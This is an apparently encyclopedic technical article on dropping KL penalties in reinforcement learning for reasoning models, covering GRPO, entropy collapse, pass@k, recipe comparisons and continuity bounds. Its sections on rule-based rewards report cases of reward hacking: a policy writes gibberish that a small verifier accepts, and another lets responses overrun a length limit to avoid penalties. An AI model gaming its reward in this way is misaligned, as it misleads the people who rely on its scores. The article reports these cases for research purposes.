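# Dropping KL penalties and entropy collapse in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

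## What are the KL penalty and policy entropy?

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The KL penalty is a term in the training objective that penalizes the model for moving away from a fixed earlier copy of itself. The "policy" is the model seen as a probability distribution, either over its next token (a word or a piece of one) or over whole responses. Policy entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible continuations. Recipes for training on human preferences typically include the KL penalty. Since 2024, many recipes for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have weakened or removed it, and in many runs that use these recipes, entropy falls towards zero.

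### Training against a program that marks answers

For example, a model might be asked how many positive divisors 60 has. The answer is 12. The model writes eight responses, sampling each at random from its own probabilities, so the working and the final number vary. A program called the verifier compares each final number with 12. If two responses end in 12, they earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct responses and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other six. This cycle repeats with other problems, often for thousands of steps.

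This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, introduced the name. The recipe kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) but replaced its reward model, a second neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer, with a function that checks the response. The function gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, on roughly 30,000 prompts covering school maths, competition maths, and instructions with constraints that a program can test. For code, the verifier can run tests instead of comparing numbers (Mao, Yu and colleagues, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026).

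The term "verifiable" slightly overstates what is checked. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) points out that a verifier that reads only the final answer doesn't check the steps before it. A response that reaches the correct answer, 12, through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward of 1 as a sound derivation.

### The GRPO objective

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). (It began life with a learned reward model; RLVR recipes swapped in a verifier.) At the start of each round the algorithm stores a copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and this copy samples G responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$ to each question q. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximize

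$$
J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{1}{G\,T_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]
$$

where

$$
A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R},\qquad
\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}.
$$

The sums only average the expression in the large brackets, first over the $T_i$ tokens of response i and then over the G responses in the group.

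$A_i$ is the advantage, which measures how much better response i scored than its group's average. It is the response's reward $R_i$ minus the group's mean reward $\bar R$, divided by the standard deviation $s_R$ of the group's rewards. In the divisor example, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If seven of the eight had been right, each correct response would get only +0.38 and the single failure would get −2.65. Rare successes and rare failures therefore carry the most weight. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, even if it had no effect on the outcome. The normalization also cancels the scale of the reward. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, marks answers +1 and −1, which gives the same advantages as 1 and 0. If all eight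 responses are right, or all are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

The probability ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the updated policy gives a token divided by the probability the stored copy gave it when sampling. It starts each round at 1. Multiplying the ratio by the advantage pushes it up for tokens with positive advantage and down for tokens with negative advantage.

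Clipping limits that push. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced clipping as part of PPO, GRPO's predecessor. With ε = 0.2, a token stops contributing gradient once its ratio rises above 1.2 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.8 if its advantage is negative. The "min" makes the limit one-sided, so if a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the full gradient still applies and moves it back.

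The last term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single next-token choice it is

$$
D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)},
$$

where v runs over the vocabulary and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy that is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The divergence is zero when the two agree and grows when the trained policy puts probability where the reference had little. Summing over the whole vocabulary at every position costs a good deal, so GRPO estimates the divergence from the sampled token alone, as $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)-1$, a quantity that is never negative. PPO-style RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward; GRPO subtracts it from the objective directly,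 which keeps it out of the advantage.

The coefficient β sets how strongly the KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. *Tulu 3* tried values from 0.1 down to 0.01 in its main experiments, and lower in some others, and found that a smaller β let the model drift further. More drift usually came with lower average scores across the full set of evaluations, though one set of runs showed the opposite.

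The KL penalty was standard when rewards came from learned models of human preference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these reward models have errors, which a policy may exploit if it is trained only to maximize their score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote that the penalty is meant to keep outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, and to act as an entropy bonus that deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

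### Two anchors

Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both keep the policy close to another policy. Clipping keeps it close to the previous policy, which the algorithm replaces every round, while the KL penalty keeps it close to a fixed reference policy.

*DAPO* gives the example of a token with probability 0.01, which clipping with ε = 0.2 allows to rise to about 0.012 in one round. The next round starts from 0.012 and allows about 0.0144. If every round used its full allowance, the token's probability would pass one half after 22 rounds without ever exceeding the limit. The KL penalty instead depends on the total change from the reference model. If the token started at its reference probability, the divergence at that position is about 0.0002 after the first round and 1.6 when the probability reaches one half. The penalty subtracts β times that divergence from the objective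 for as long as the policy stays there.

Clipping limits how fast the policy changes, while the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the reference policy. In a run of finite length, the speed of change also affects how far the policy moves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) observes that PPO's built-in limit on divergence from a recent policy also makes divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly.

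How much clipping and the KL penalty each restrain the policy depends on the details of training. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per round. The policy still equals the stored copy when that update is computed, so every ratio is exactly 1, clipping has no effect, and the KL term is the only part of the formula that restrains the policy. *DAPO* starts from the same formula but drops the KL term, on the ground that a long-reasoning model will move far from its start anyway. It makes 16 updates per round, so clipping does take effect. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative version of GRPO that resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each outer iteration, so the penalty covers only the distance since the last reset.

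### Entropy, per token and per response

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a next-token distribution with probabilities p(v) it is

$$
H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).
$$

Suppose that the model, partway through a solution, gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Then

$$
H = 0.7(0.357)+0.2(1.609)+0.1(2.303)\approx 0.80\ \text{nats},
$$

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. That is about as much uncertainty as a free choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. If training sharpens the distribution to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, entropy falls to 0.11 nats. Entropy of zero means that one token has all the probability and the model will write the same thing every time.

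Entropy and distance from the reference are separate quantities, even though sharpening changes both. The sharpened policy lies 0.28 nats in KL divergence from the earlier reference, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A policy that gives the same three tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 lies 1.17 nats from the reference, about four times as far. Its entropy is the same as the reference's, 0.80 nats, so someone tracking only entropy would miss the change. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a case where controlling entropy did not replace the KL penalty. Training against a sentiment score without the penalty produced gibberish, and adding a bonus that held entropy up produced more varied gibberish. Both policies scored about equally well on sentiment.

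"Policy entropy" has two meanings in this literature. In training logs, it nearly always means token-averaged entropy, which is H computed at every position of a response, averaged over those positions, and then averaged over responses. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) uses the term in this sense. The other meaning is the entropy of the distribution over all complete responses, with each response treated as one outcome. Yu and colleagues insist on distinguishing the two.

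The entropy of whole responses is the expected sum of the token entropies along a response. Unlike the logged per-token average, it is not divided by length. A policy that writes 500 tokens at an average of 0.2 nats each has about 100 nats of whole-response entropy. If training doubles the length and halves the average to 0.1 nats, whole-response entropy is still about 100 nats, but the logged curve falls by 50%. Responses often grow longer during this kind of training, so the logged curve cannot be used to measure how many different solutions a model can still produce.

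Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in the logged, token-averaged policy entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, describes a sharp drop during training that leads to overconfidence and a plateau in performance. *DAPO* reports that entropy dropped quickly in its first runs with PPO and GRPO, and that the sampled responses in some groups were nearly identical. This could stall learning in GRPO because its advantage formula uses only differences in reward within a group, and identical answers receive the same reward.

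### pass@k

Accuracy on a single try can hide a loss of variety, so researchers also report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Sample n responses per problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and average this quantity over problems:

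$$
1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.
$$

The fraction is the chance that k responses drawn from the n are all wrong. In the divisor example, n = 8 and c = 2, so the estimate is 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.79 for k = 4.

Two models can both score 50% at pass@1 if one solves every problem half of the time and the other always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest. At pass@10, the first scores 99.9% and the second still scores 50%. Chen and colleagues found that variety mattered in the same way when they changed the sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities as it generates text. For a model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a more varied set of attempts is more likely to contain one that works.

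### The two questions

In theory, setting β to zero gives up a continuity guarantee. When β is positive, a small error in the reward changes the optimal policy only slightly. Small reward errors are normal because a verifier can accept flawed reasoning, so the guarantee would be useful if it is strong enough at the values of β used in practice.

Stiennon and colleagues treated the KL term as an entropy bonus, which suggests that removing it should let entropy collapse. Researchers disagree about whether this happens in RLVR. *ERPO* (2026) credits the KL term with part of GRPO's stability. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites an argument by Liu and colleagues that the penalty preserves entropy, but omits the penalty from its own training on the grounds that the practical effect on reasoning tasks is "often negligible or counterproductive".

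## Which training recipes dropped the KL penalty, and why?

DeepSeek cut the coefficient of the KL penalty from 0.04 in its first GRPO model, in 2024, to 0.001 in its R1 models, in 2025. Several other open projects removed the penalty altogether in March 2025, and more followed. However, a trillion-parameter run published in July 2026 still includes it.

### Practice from 2024 to 2026

*DeepSeekMath* stayed close to ordinary RLHF. It used a learned reward model, started training from a model already fine-tuned on worked solutions, and capped responses at 1,024 tokens.

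*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) changed nearly all of this. To train R1-Zero, the first of its two models, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained base model. It scored responses with rules that check the answer and the format, and eventually allowed up to 65,536 tokens per response. It set the KL coefficient β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so by the end the penalty measured distance from the step-10,000 policy rather than from the base model.

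In the first reinforcement learning stage of the second model, R1, the KL penalty and clipping both constrained the model only loosely. This stage used the same β and the same resets, with a clipping parameter ε of 10. The lower clipping limit was therefore 1 − 10 = −9, which a ratio of probabilities can never reach, and the upper limit of 11 let a token's probability rise elevenfold in one round.

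In March 2025, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reported training with PPO and simple answer checks "without any KL regularization". *DAPO* and Dr. GRPO both removed the KL penalty from GRPO in the same month. Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), also corrects a bias towards increasingly long wrong answers. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the recipes without a KL term, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that kept it.

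He, Liu and colleagues (*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, 2025) tried a KL coefficient of β = 0.001, then set it to zero for their released models. Du, Liu and colleagues (*UloRL*, 2025) followed DAPO in removing the KL penalty from their Tencent recipe for responses of up to 128,000 tokens, but gave no reason of their own.

Other developers adopted only parts of DAPO. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a recipe for unusually long training runs, used DAPO's separate clipping limits and prompt filtering, but kept the KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model. *Ring-Zero* (2026), the trillion-parameter run, penalizes divergence from a frozen reference model in its first stage.

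These recipes come only from developers who publish their methods, so they cannot show what closed laboratories do. *DAPO* states that OpenAI's post on o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 concealed key training details. DeepSeek's report now gives the KL coefficient, the clipping parameter and the reset interval, but OpenAI still has not disclosed the corresponding settings for o1.

In the table, a dash marks an unknown setting.

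| Model or recipe | Date | β | Reference | Clipping range | Entropy measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 2024 | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| *DeepSeekMath* | February 2024 | 0.04 | starting model; new copy each iteration in the iterative version | no effect (one update per round) | — |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2025 | 0.001 | new copy every 400 steps | ε = 10 (R1, first stage) | — |
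| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | March 2025 | 0 | none | — | — |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | 0 | none | 0.2 below, 0.28 above | higher upper clipping limit |
| Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* | March 2025 | 0 | none | — | — |
| Skywork-OR1, from He and colleagues | 2025 | 0 | none | no effect in the 7B and 32B models (one update per round) | entropy bonus with a target of 0.2 |
| UloRL, from Du and colleagues | 2025 | 0 | none | no effect (all ratios set to 1) | skips tokens the model already predicts confidently when entropy is low |
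| *Scaling Up RL* | July 2025 | above 0 | periodic reset | separate upper and lower limits | KL penalty with resets |
| *Ring-Zero*, first stage | July 2026 | above 0 | frozen | limits each token's weight but keeps its gradient | — |

### Does long reasoning require a distant policy?

*DAPO* argues that the KL penalty "is not necessary" because a long-reasoning model can move far from its starting point during training. That observation doesn't establish the conclusion, since the model may not need to drift so far, and some of the drift may do harm.

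*DeepSeek-R1* kept the KL penalty. Its developers also expected the policy to diverge a good deal from its starting point over thousands of steps, but they responded by updating the reference model during training. With this setup, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. Long reasoning can therefore develop with a KL term in the objective, at least when β is small and the reference is updated along with the policy. R1-Zero doesn't show that it could have developed with a strong penalty for moving away from the base model.

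The argument for removing the KL penalty is stronger when the penalty is part of the reward, as it usually is in PPO. The penalty then adds up over the tokens of a response, and *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this may discourage longer responses. Suppose the policy diverges from the reference by 0.1 nats per token, β is 0.001, and a correct answer receives a reward of 1. The penalty is 0.05 for a 500-token response but 1.0 for a 10,000-token response, which cancels the entire reward for a correct answer. GRPO averages the penalty over tokens, so length alone does not increase it.

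He and colleagues have the most direct evidence that the KL penalty can hinder training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages with β = 0.001. In the second stage, the penalty pulled the policy back until its divergence from the reference was close to zero, and AIME scores stopped improving much. A second-stage run with β = 0 didn't have this problem. But both stages used the original model as the reference, even though the policy had already moved away from it in the first stage. Resetting the reference to the current policy at the start of the second stage would have brought the penalty to zero at that point, but He and colleagues did not test this. Their result counts against a fixed reference more than against the KL penalty itself.

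### Is a rule-based reward hard to game?

Another reason for dropping the penalty, reported in Interconnects' newsletter review *Recent reasoning research*, is that many researchers consider it unnecessary when there is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested part of this claim by training models against several verifiers. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o independently marked responses to 1,000 training questions. One verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to judge answers. With this verifier, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's marks after about 450 iterations because the policy had learned to produce single symbols and gibberish that the verifier accepted, and training eventually collapsed. Rewards from a rule-based verifier stayed close to GPT-4o's marks throughout. This is good evidence that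 rules are harder to exploit than a small trained judge, although the comparison would miss any exploit that also fooled GPT-4o.

DeepSeek also found that policies learned to exploit neural reward models in large-scale training, so it avoided them for reasoning tasks. It used them for general helpfulness in R1's final stage, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. That stage kept most of the earlier settings, so it probably included a KL penalty of about 0.001, which evidently was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

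This reason for dropping the penalty applies only when the verifier is rule-based, and UloRL's is not. Du and colleagues considered rule-based checks prone to misjudgment in complex cases, so they used a generative model to decide whether an answer matched the reference answer. They therefore followed DAPO in removing the penalty, but without the rule-based reward that had made removal look safe. Their reported scores are high and nothing in their results suggests that the policy exploited the verifier, but their recipe still needs a separate justification for dropping the penalty.

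Rule-based grading also makes mistakes, which developers work hard to avoid. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer became an integer, which a program can parse reliably. According to Interconnects, the developers of Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model, excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof-based questions because a model can answer them correctly through wrong reasoning.

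A policy can also exploit how a recipe uses a verifier, even if the verifier is sound. In one experiment with a rule-based verifier and no KL penalty, He and colleagues ignored responses that ran past the length limit, to avoid punishing unfinished reasoning. Accuracy on the finished responses rose, but overall training accuracy fell because the model let more and more responses run past the limit, where failures were not penalized. They said this appeared to be a form of reward hacking.

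### What does the reference copy cost?

Removing the penalty also saves memory and computation, since training no longer requires storing the reference model or running it on every response. For the 671-billion-parameter model behind R1, a copy at two bytes per parameter takes about 1.3 terabytes. Training with the Adam optimizer commonly needs around 16 bytes per parameter, so the frozen copy adds only roughly an eighth to that memory.

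The reference model doesn't have to stay in GPU memory. DeepSeek's system loads it, uses it to score the finished responses, and then moves it to ordinary memory or disk. Scoring is also faster than generation, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel but has to generate new ones one at a time. *DAPO* notes that the longest responses typically dominate generation time. Dropping the penalty still saves memory and computation, which probably matters most to groups with few GPUs, but that isn't evidence about whether the penalty helps training. GRPO had already made a larger saving by discarding PPO's value model, a second network of similar size that also needs training.

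### Reasons for keeping the term

Developers who keep the penalty mostly cite stability. *Ring-Zero* uses it to stop the policy from drifting too far from the reference, and describes β as balancing exploration and stability. *Scaling Up RL* presents the penalty and the resets together as a remedy for both instability and entropy collapse.

Resetting the reference model weakens the KL penalty, because the penalty starts again from zero each time. A policy that moves a little between resets can end up very far from the original model while the penalty stays small. In R1-Zero, DeepSeek made 16 updates per round of sampling and reset the reference every 25 rounds, or 400 updates. Like clipping, the penalty then limits how far the policy moves, but over hundreds of updates instead of within one round.

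*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a GRPO baseline with a KL penalty of β = 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath, but measures divergence from the policy that generated the current batch. These controlled experiments start from untrained models, so no earlier model could serve as a reference. The penalty stabilizes repeated updates on the same data, and without it the baseline collapsed when rewards were sparse. This is a reason to limit how fast a policy changes, but it isn't evidence about whether a model should stay near its starting point.

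The choice to drop the KL penalty evidently depends on more than the starting model. Interconnects suggests that removing the penalty makes sense for a base model, which has to change a lot to become a reasoning model, but that the penalty could still help a model already tuned to follow instructions. However, *Ring-Zero* starts from a base model and keeps the penalty, while Skywork-OR1 starts from a model already fine-tuned on long reasoning and omits it. Neither case refutes the suggestion.

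### DAPO's results leave the KL term untested

*DAPO* did much to popularize removing the KL penalty, but it is easy to mistake its main results for evidence that removal helps. The paper adds its techniques one at a time in training Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, and reports average accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts per problem.

| Training recipe | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
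| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| + gradual penalty for excessive length | 41 | +3 |
| + equal weight for every token in the loss | 42 | +1 |
| + filtering out prompts with all-right or all-wrong groups | 50 | +8 |

No row in the table isolates the effect of the KL penalty. *DAPO* doesn't give the baseline's β, so every run may have omitted the penalty, or a later run may have dropped it. Because the additions are cumulative, each gain also depends on the earlier ones. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and some of the gains are smaller than that.

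*DAPO* reports scoring 50 points, against the 47 that DeepSeek reported for the same base model, with half as many training steps. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports beating DeepSeek's model in a tenth of the steps. Interconnects cautions that step counts mean little across projects with different batch sizes and numbers of updates. Both comparisons also change many things besides the KL term, so they show that a recipe without the penalty can match or beat one from DeepSeek, but not that removing the penalty caused the improvement. Interconnects quotes a more specific finding from *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, that removing the penalty from both the loss and the reward gave the best stability and final performance.

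### Equal values of β can mean different penalties

The same β value in the table of recipes can impose quite different restraints, partly because recipes apply the penalty in different places. PPO-style RLHF puts it in the reward and GRPO puts it in the loss, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that further versions exist. A penalty in the reward becomes part of the advantage and is subject to clipping. In GRPO's loss, the penalty is outside the clipped term, so it keeps acting on a token after clipping has removed the reward's effect.

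The penalty's relative weight also depends on the size of the reward and the makeup of the batch. Tulu 3 gave 10 points for a correct answer, so before any normalization its β of 0.01 was equivalent to 0.001 with a reward of 1. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong add nothing to the reward term but still contribute to the penalty. If half of the groups are like this, the penalty has twice the relative weight it would have with them filtered out. He and colleagues removed such groups partly for this reason.

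The estimator itself is a subtler source of difference. GRPO's formula for a sampled token, often called k3, gives the right KL divergence on average when the policy being updated is the one that produced the samples. Training uses the gradient of the formula, however, and *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that this differs from the gradient of the KL divergence. For each sampled token, the size of the push is

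$$
\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\ \text{ for the KL divergence,}\qquad 1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\ \text{ for k3,}
$$

where a positive value means that the penalty lowers the token's probability.

If training has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the true gradient pushes it down with a strength of 3.91, but k3 pushes with only 0.98, and never with more than 1 however far the probability rises. If the probability has instead fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, the values are −3.91 and −49, so k3 pushes it back up more than twelve times as hard as the true gradient does, though only on the rare occasions when the model samples that token. The k3 penalty therefore does little to stop a token from becoming dominant, but strongly resists large drops in the probability of tokens that the reference favoured. This asymmetry may partly explain why a coefficient of only 0.001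 could pull Skywork's policy back so strongly.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the k3 estimator by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling. When the product is differentiated, the unwanted terms cancel, leaving the logarithm weighted by that ratio. Without the correction, and with fresh samples, k3's gradient is on average the gradient of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the divergence with the two policies swapped. The two divergences are nearly equal when the policies are close, but differ more as the policies move apart. The standard formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty assumes the unswapped version, so it is only approximate for recipes that use plain k3.

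## Why does a KL-regularized optimum vary continuously with the reward?

When two ways of answering earn almost the same reward, an optimal policy with no KL penalty always uses the better one, however small the difference. A tiny error in the reward can therefore make the policy switch entirely from one to the other. With the penalty, the optimal policy splits its probability between the two, and a tiny error changes the split only slightly.

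### The optimal policy for one prompt

Take a single prompt and treat each complete response y as one choice with reward r(y). The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$
J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.
$$

The policy that maximizes it is

$$
\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.
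$$

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

To see why this is the maximum, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

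$$
J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).
$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so only π* maximizes the objective.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the formula depends on how often the reference model is already right. If it answers correctly with probability p, the optimal policy answers correctly with probability

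$$
\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.
$$

How much a KL penalty limits the optimal policy's success rate depends on how often the reference model already solves the problem. At β = 0.1, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000. If the reference model solves a problem a quarter of the time, the optimal policy solves it 99.99% of the time. If the reference solves it once in a million attempts, the optimal policy solves it only 2.2% of the time.

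Under the optimal policy, responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. Suppose the reference model, on the divisor problem, writes three sound derivations for every one with two cancelling mistakes. Both kinds earn a reward of 1, so the optimal policy keeps the ratio at three to one. As β grows, the optimal policy approaches the reference model, and as β shrinks towards zero, it concentrates on the highest-reward responses, still in their reference proportions.

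### How far can a reward error move the optimum?

Suppose that marking errors change each response's reward by at most ε, up or down, and write $\hat\pi^*$ for the policy that is optimal under the erroneous reward. Each error multiplies $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ by a factor between $e^{-\varepsilon/\beta}$ and $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. Z is a weighted sum of these exponentials, so it changes by a factor in the same range. A response's probability is the ratio of the two, and in the worst case both changes push it the same way. Therefore

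$$
\big|\log\hat\pi^*(y)-\log\pi^*(y)\big|\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{\beta}.
$$

A second bound limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. Let S be any such set, for example all responses that use a particular method. The odds of S are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, so Z cancels. The top and bottom of that fraction each change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$, and the odds change by at most $e^{2\varepsilon/\beta}$. A given change in odds moves a probability most when the move is centred on one half, which gives

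$$
\big|\hat\pi^*(S)-\pi^*(S)\big|\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon/\beta}-1}{e^{\varepsilon/\beta}+1}=\tanh\frac{\varepsilon}{2\beta}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2\beta}.
$$

The argument works for every set, so the total variation distance is at most ε/(2β). The reward-policy map, which takes each reward function to its optimal policy, is therefore Lipschitz continuous, which means the policy changes by at most 1/(2β) times the change in the reward.

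Both bounds are useful because each is tighter for some behaviours. With ε = 0.02 and β = 0.1, the total variation bound is 0.1, which on its own would let a one-in-a-million behaviour rise to 10%. The bound on log-probabilities limits that behaviour to about 1.5 in a million. For a behaviour that starts at 50%, the total variation bound gives a limit of 60%, while the bound on log-probabilities gives 75%.

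Neither bound depends on the length of the responses, the number of possible responses, or the reference probabilities. An error that affects every response equally, such as a verifier scoring each one 0.02 too high, doesn't change the optimal policy, because it cancels between the exponential and Z. The bounds therefore hold with ε set to half the gap between the largest and smallest errors.

### A sound method and a shortcut

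Suppose a model can solve a certain type of problem by a sound method, A, which earns an average reward of 0.80, or by a shortcut, B, which earns 0.79. The verifier then starts accepting a few of B's wrong answers, which raises B's average reward to 0.81. If the reference model uses the two methods equally often, the optimal policies are as follows.

| | Reward for A | Reward for B | Probability of A, no penalty | Probability of A, β = 0.1 |
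|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct marking | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.525 |
| With the error | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.475 |

For the last column, the formula reduces to

$$
\pi^*(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)/\beta}}.
$$

Dividing A's lead of 0.01 by 0.1 gives 0.1, so A's probability is 1/(1 + e^{−0.1}) = 0.525. After the error, the lead is −0.01 and the probability is 0.475.

The change of 0.05 is half the bound for ε = 0.02 because the whole error falls on B. Raising B's reward by 0.02 has the same effect as raising it by 0.01 and lowering A's by 0.01. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.05, almost exactly the actual change.

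With the penalty, the probability of A rises gradually with its reward lead instead of jumping, and β sets the range of leads over which it rises. As A's lead goes from −2β to 2β, its probability rises from 12% to 88%. Reward errors much smaller than β therefore have little effect, while errors several times β can reverse the policy almost as completely as they would without a penalty.

GRPO's usual estimator, k3, complicates this, because with fresh samples it in effect penalizes the swapped divergence. For a single choice, the optimum under the swapped penalty is

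$$
\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},
$$

where λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This policy also varies continuously with the reward, and in the example it gives A the same probabilities to three decimal places. The uniform bound on log-probabilities no longer holds, though. For small errors, the limit for each response becomes 2ε/β times π(y)/π_ref(y), so a response that training has made ten times as likely can be ten times as sensitive.

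### The theorems of *The Policy Cliff*

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a more general theory of what happens without a penalty. It treats the model as choosing one token at a time in a Markov decision process, a standard framework for step-by-step decisions. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. A token's optimal value is the total reward the model can expect if it writes that token and then continues as well as possible. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is below 1. Xu traces how an error in the reward affects the optimal values, then the set of best tokens, and then the policy.

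The optimal values are Lipschitz in the reward. If two reward functions differ by at most ε at every step, their optimal values differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

The set of best tokens is less stable. Xu proves that it is upper hemi-continuous, which means that if a sequence of reward functions converges to R and a token is best under each of them, it is also among the best under R. So with a finite vocabulary, a small enough error cannot make a clearly inferior token the best one. But it can remove tokens from the set. If A and B tie and an error raises B's value slightly, the set shrinks from {A, B} to {B}. Because tokens can drop out this way, the set is not lower hemi-continuous.

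The unpenalized policy is continuous at a reward R if the best token in every state stays unique for all rewards close to R. With a finite vocabulary, the policy then doesn't change at all until an error is large enough to change which token is best. In the example, A is the only best method at first and B is the only best method afterwards, so the policy is continuous at both rewards. But an error of 0.02 still switches the policy from A to B, because the two rewards lie on opposite sides of a tie.

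At the tie itself, the policy jumps. Xu proves this by raising the value of one tied token by ε and working backwards to a reward function that produces those values. That function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε but makes the raised token the only best one. However small ε is, a policy that had always chosen a different tied token must switch completely, and one that had spread its probability evenly over m tied tokens moves a total variation distance of (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two tokens and 0.9 for ten.

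Xu argues that rewards of 0 and 1 make ties far more common, since every route to a correct answer earns the same reward. Even a mistaken step can tie with a sound one, because the best continuation may correct the mistake. But discounting breaks ties between correct responses of different lengths. The discounted value of a reward at the end of a response shrinks with every additional token, so a short correct response has a higher value than a long one. Xu describes the two as equally good, which is exactly true only when γ = 1, where the bound on the values is infinite.

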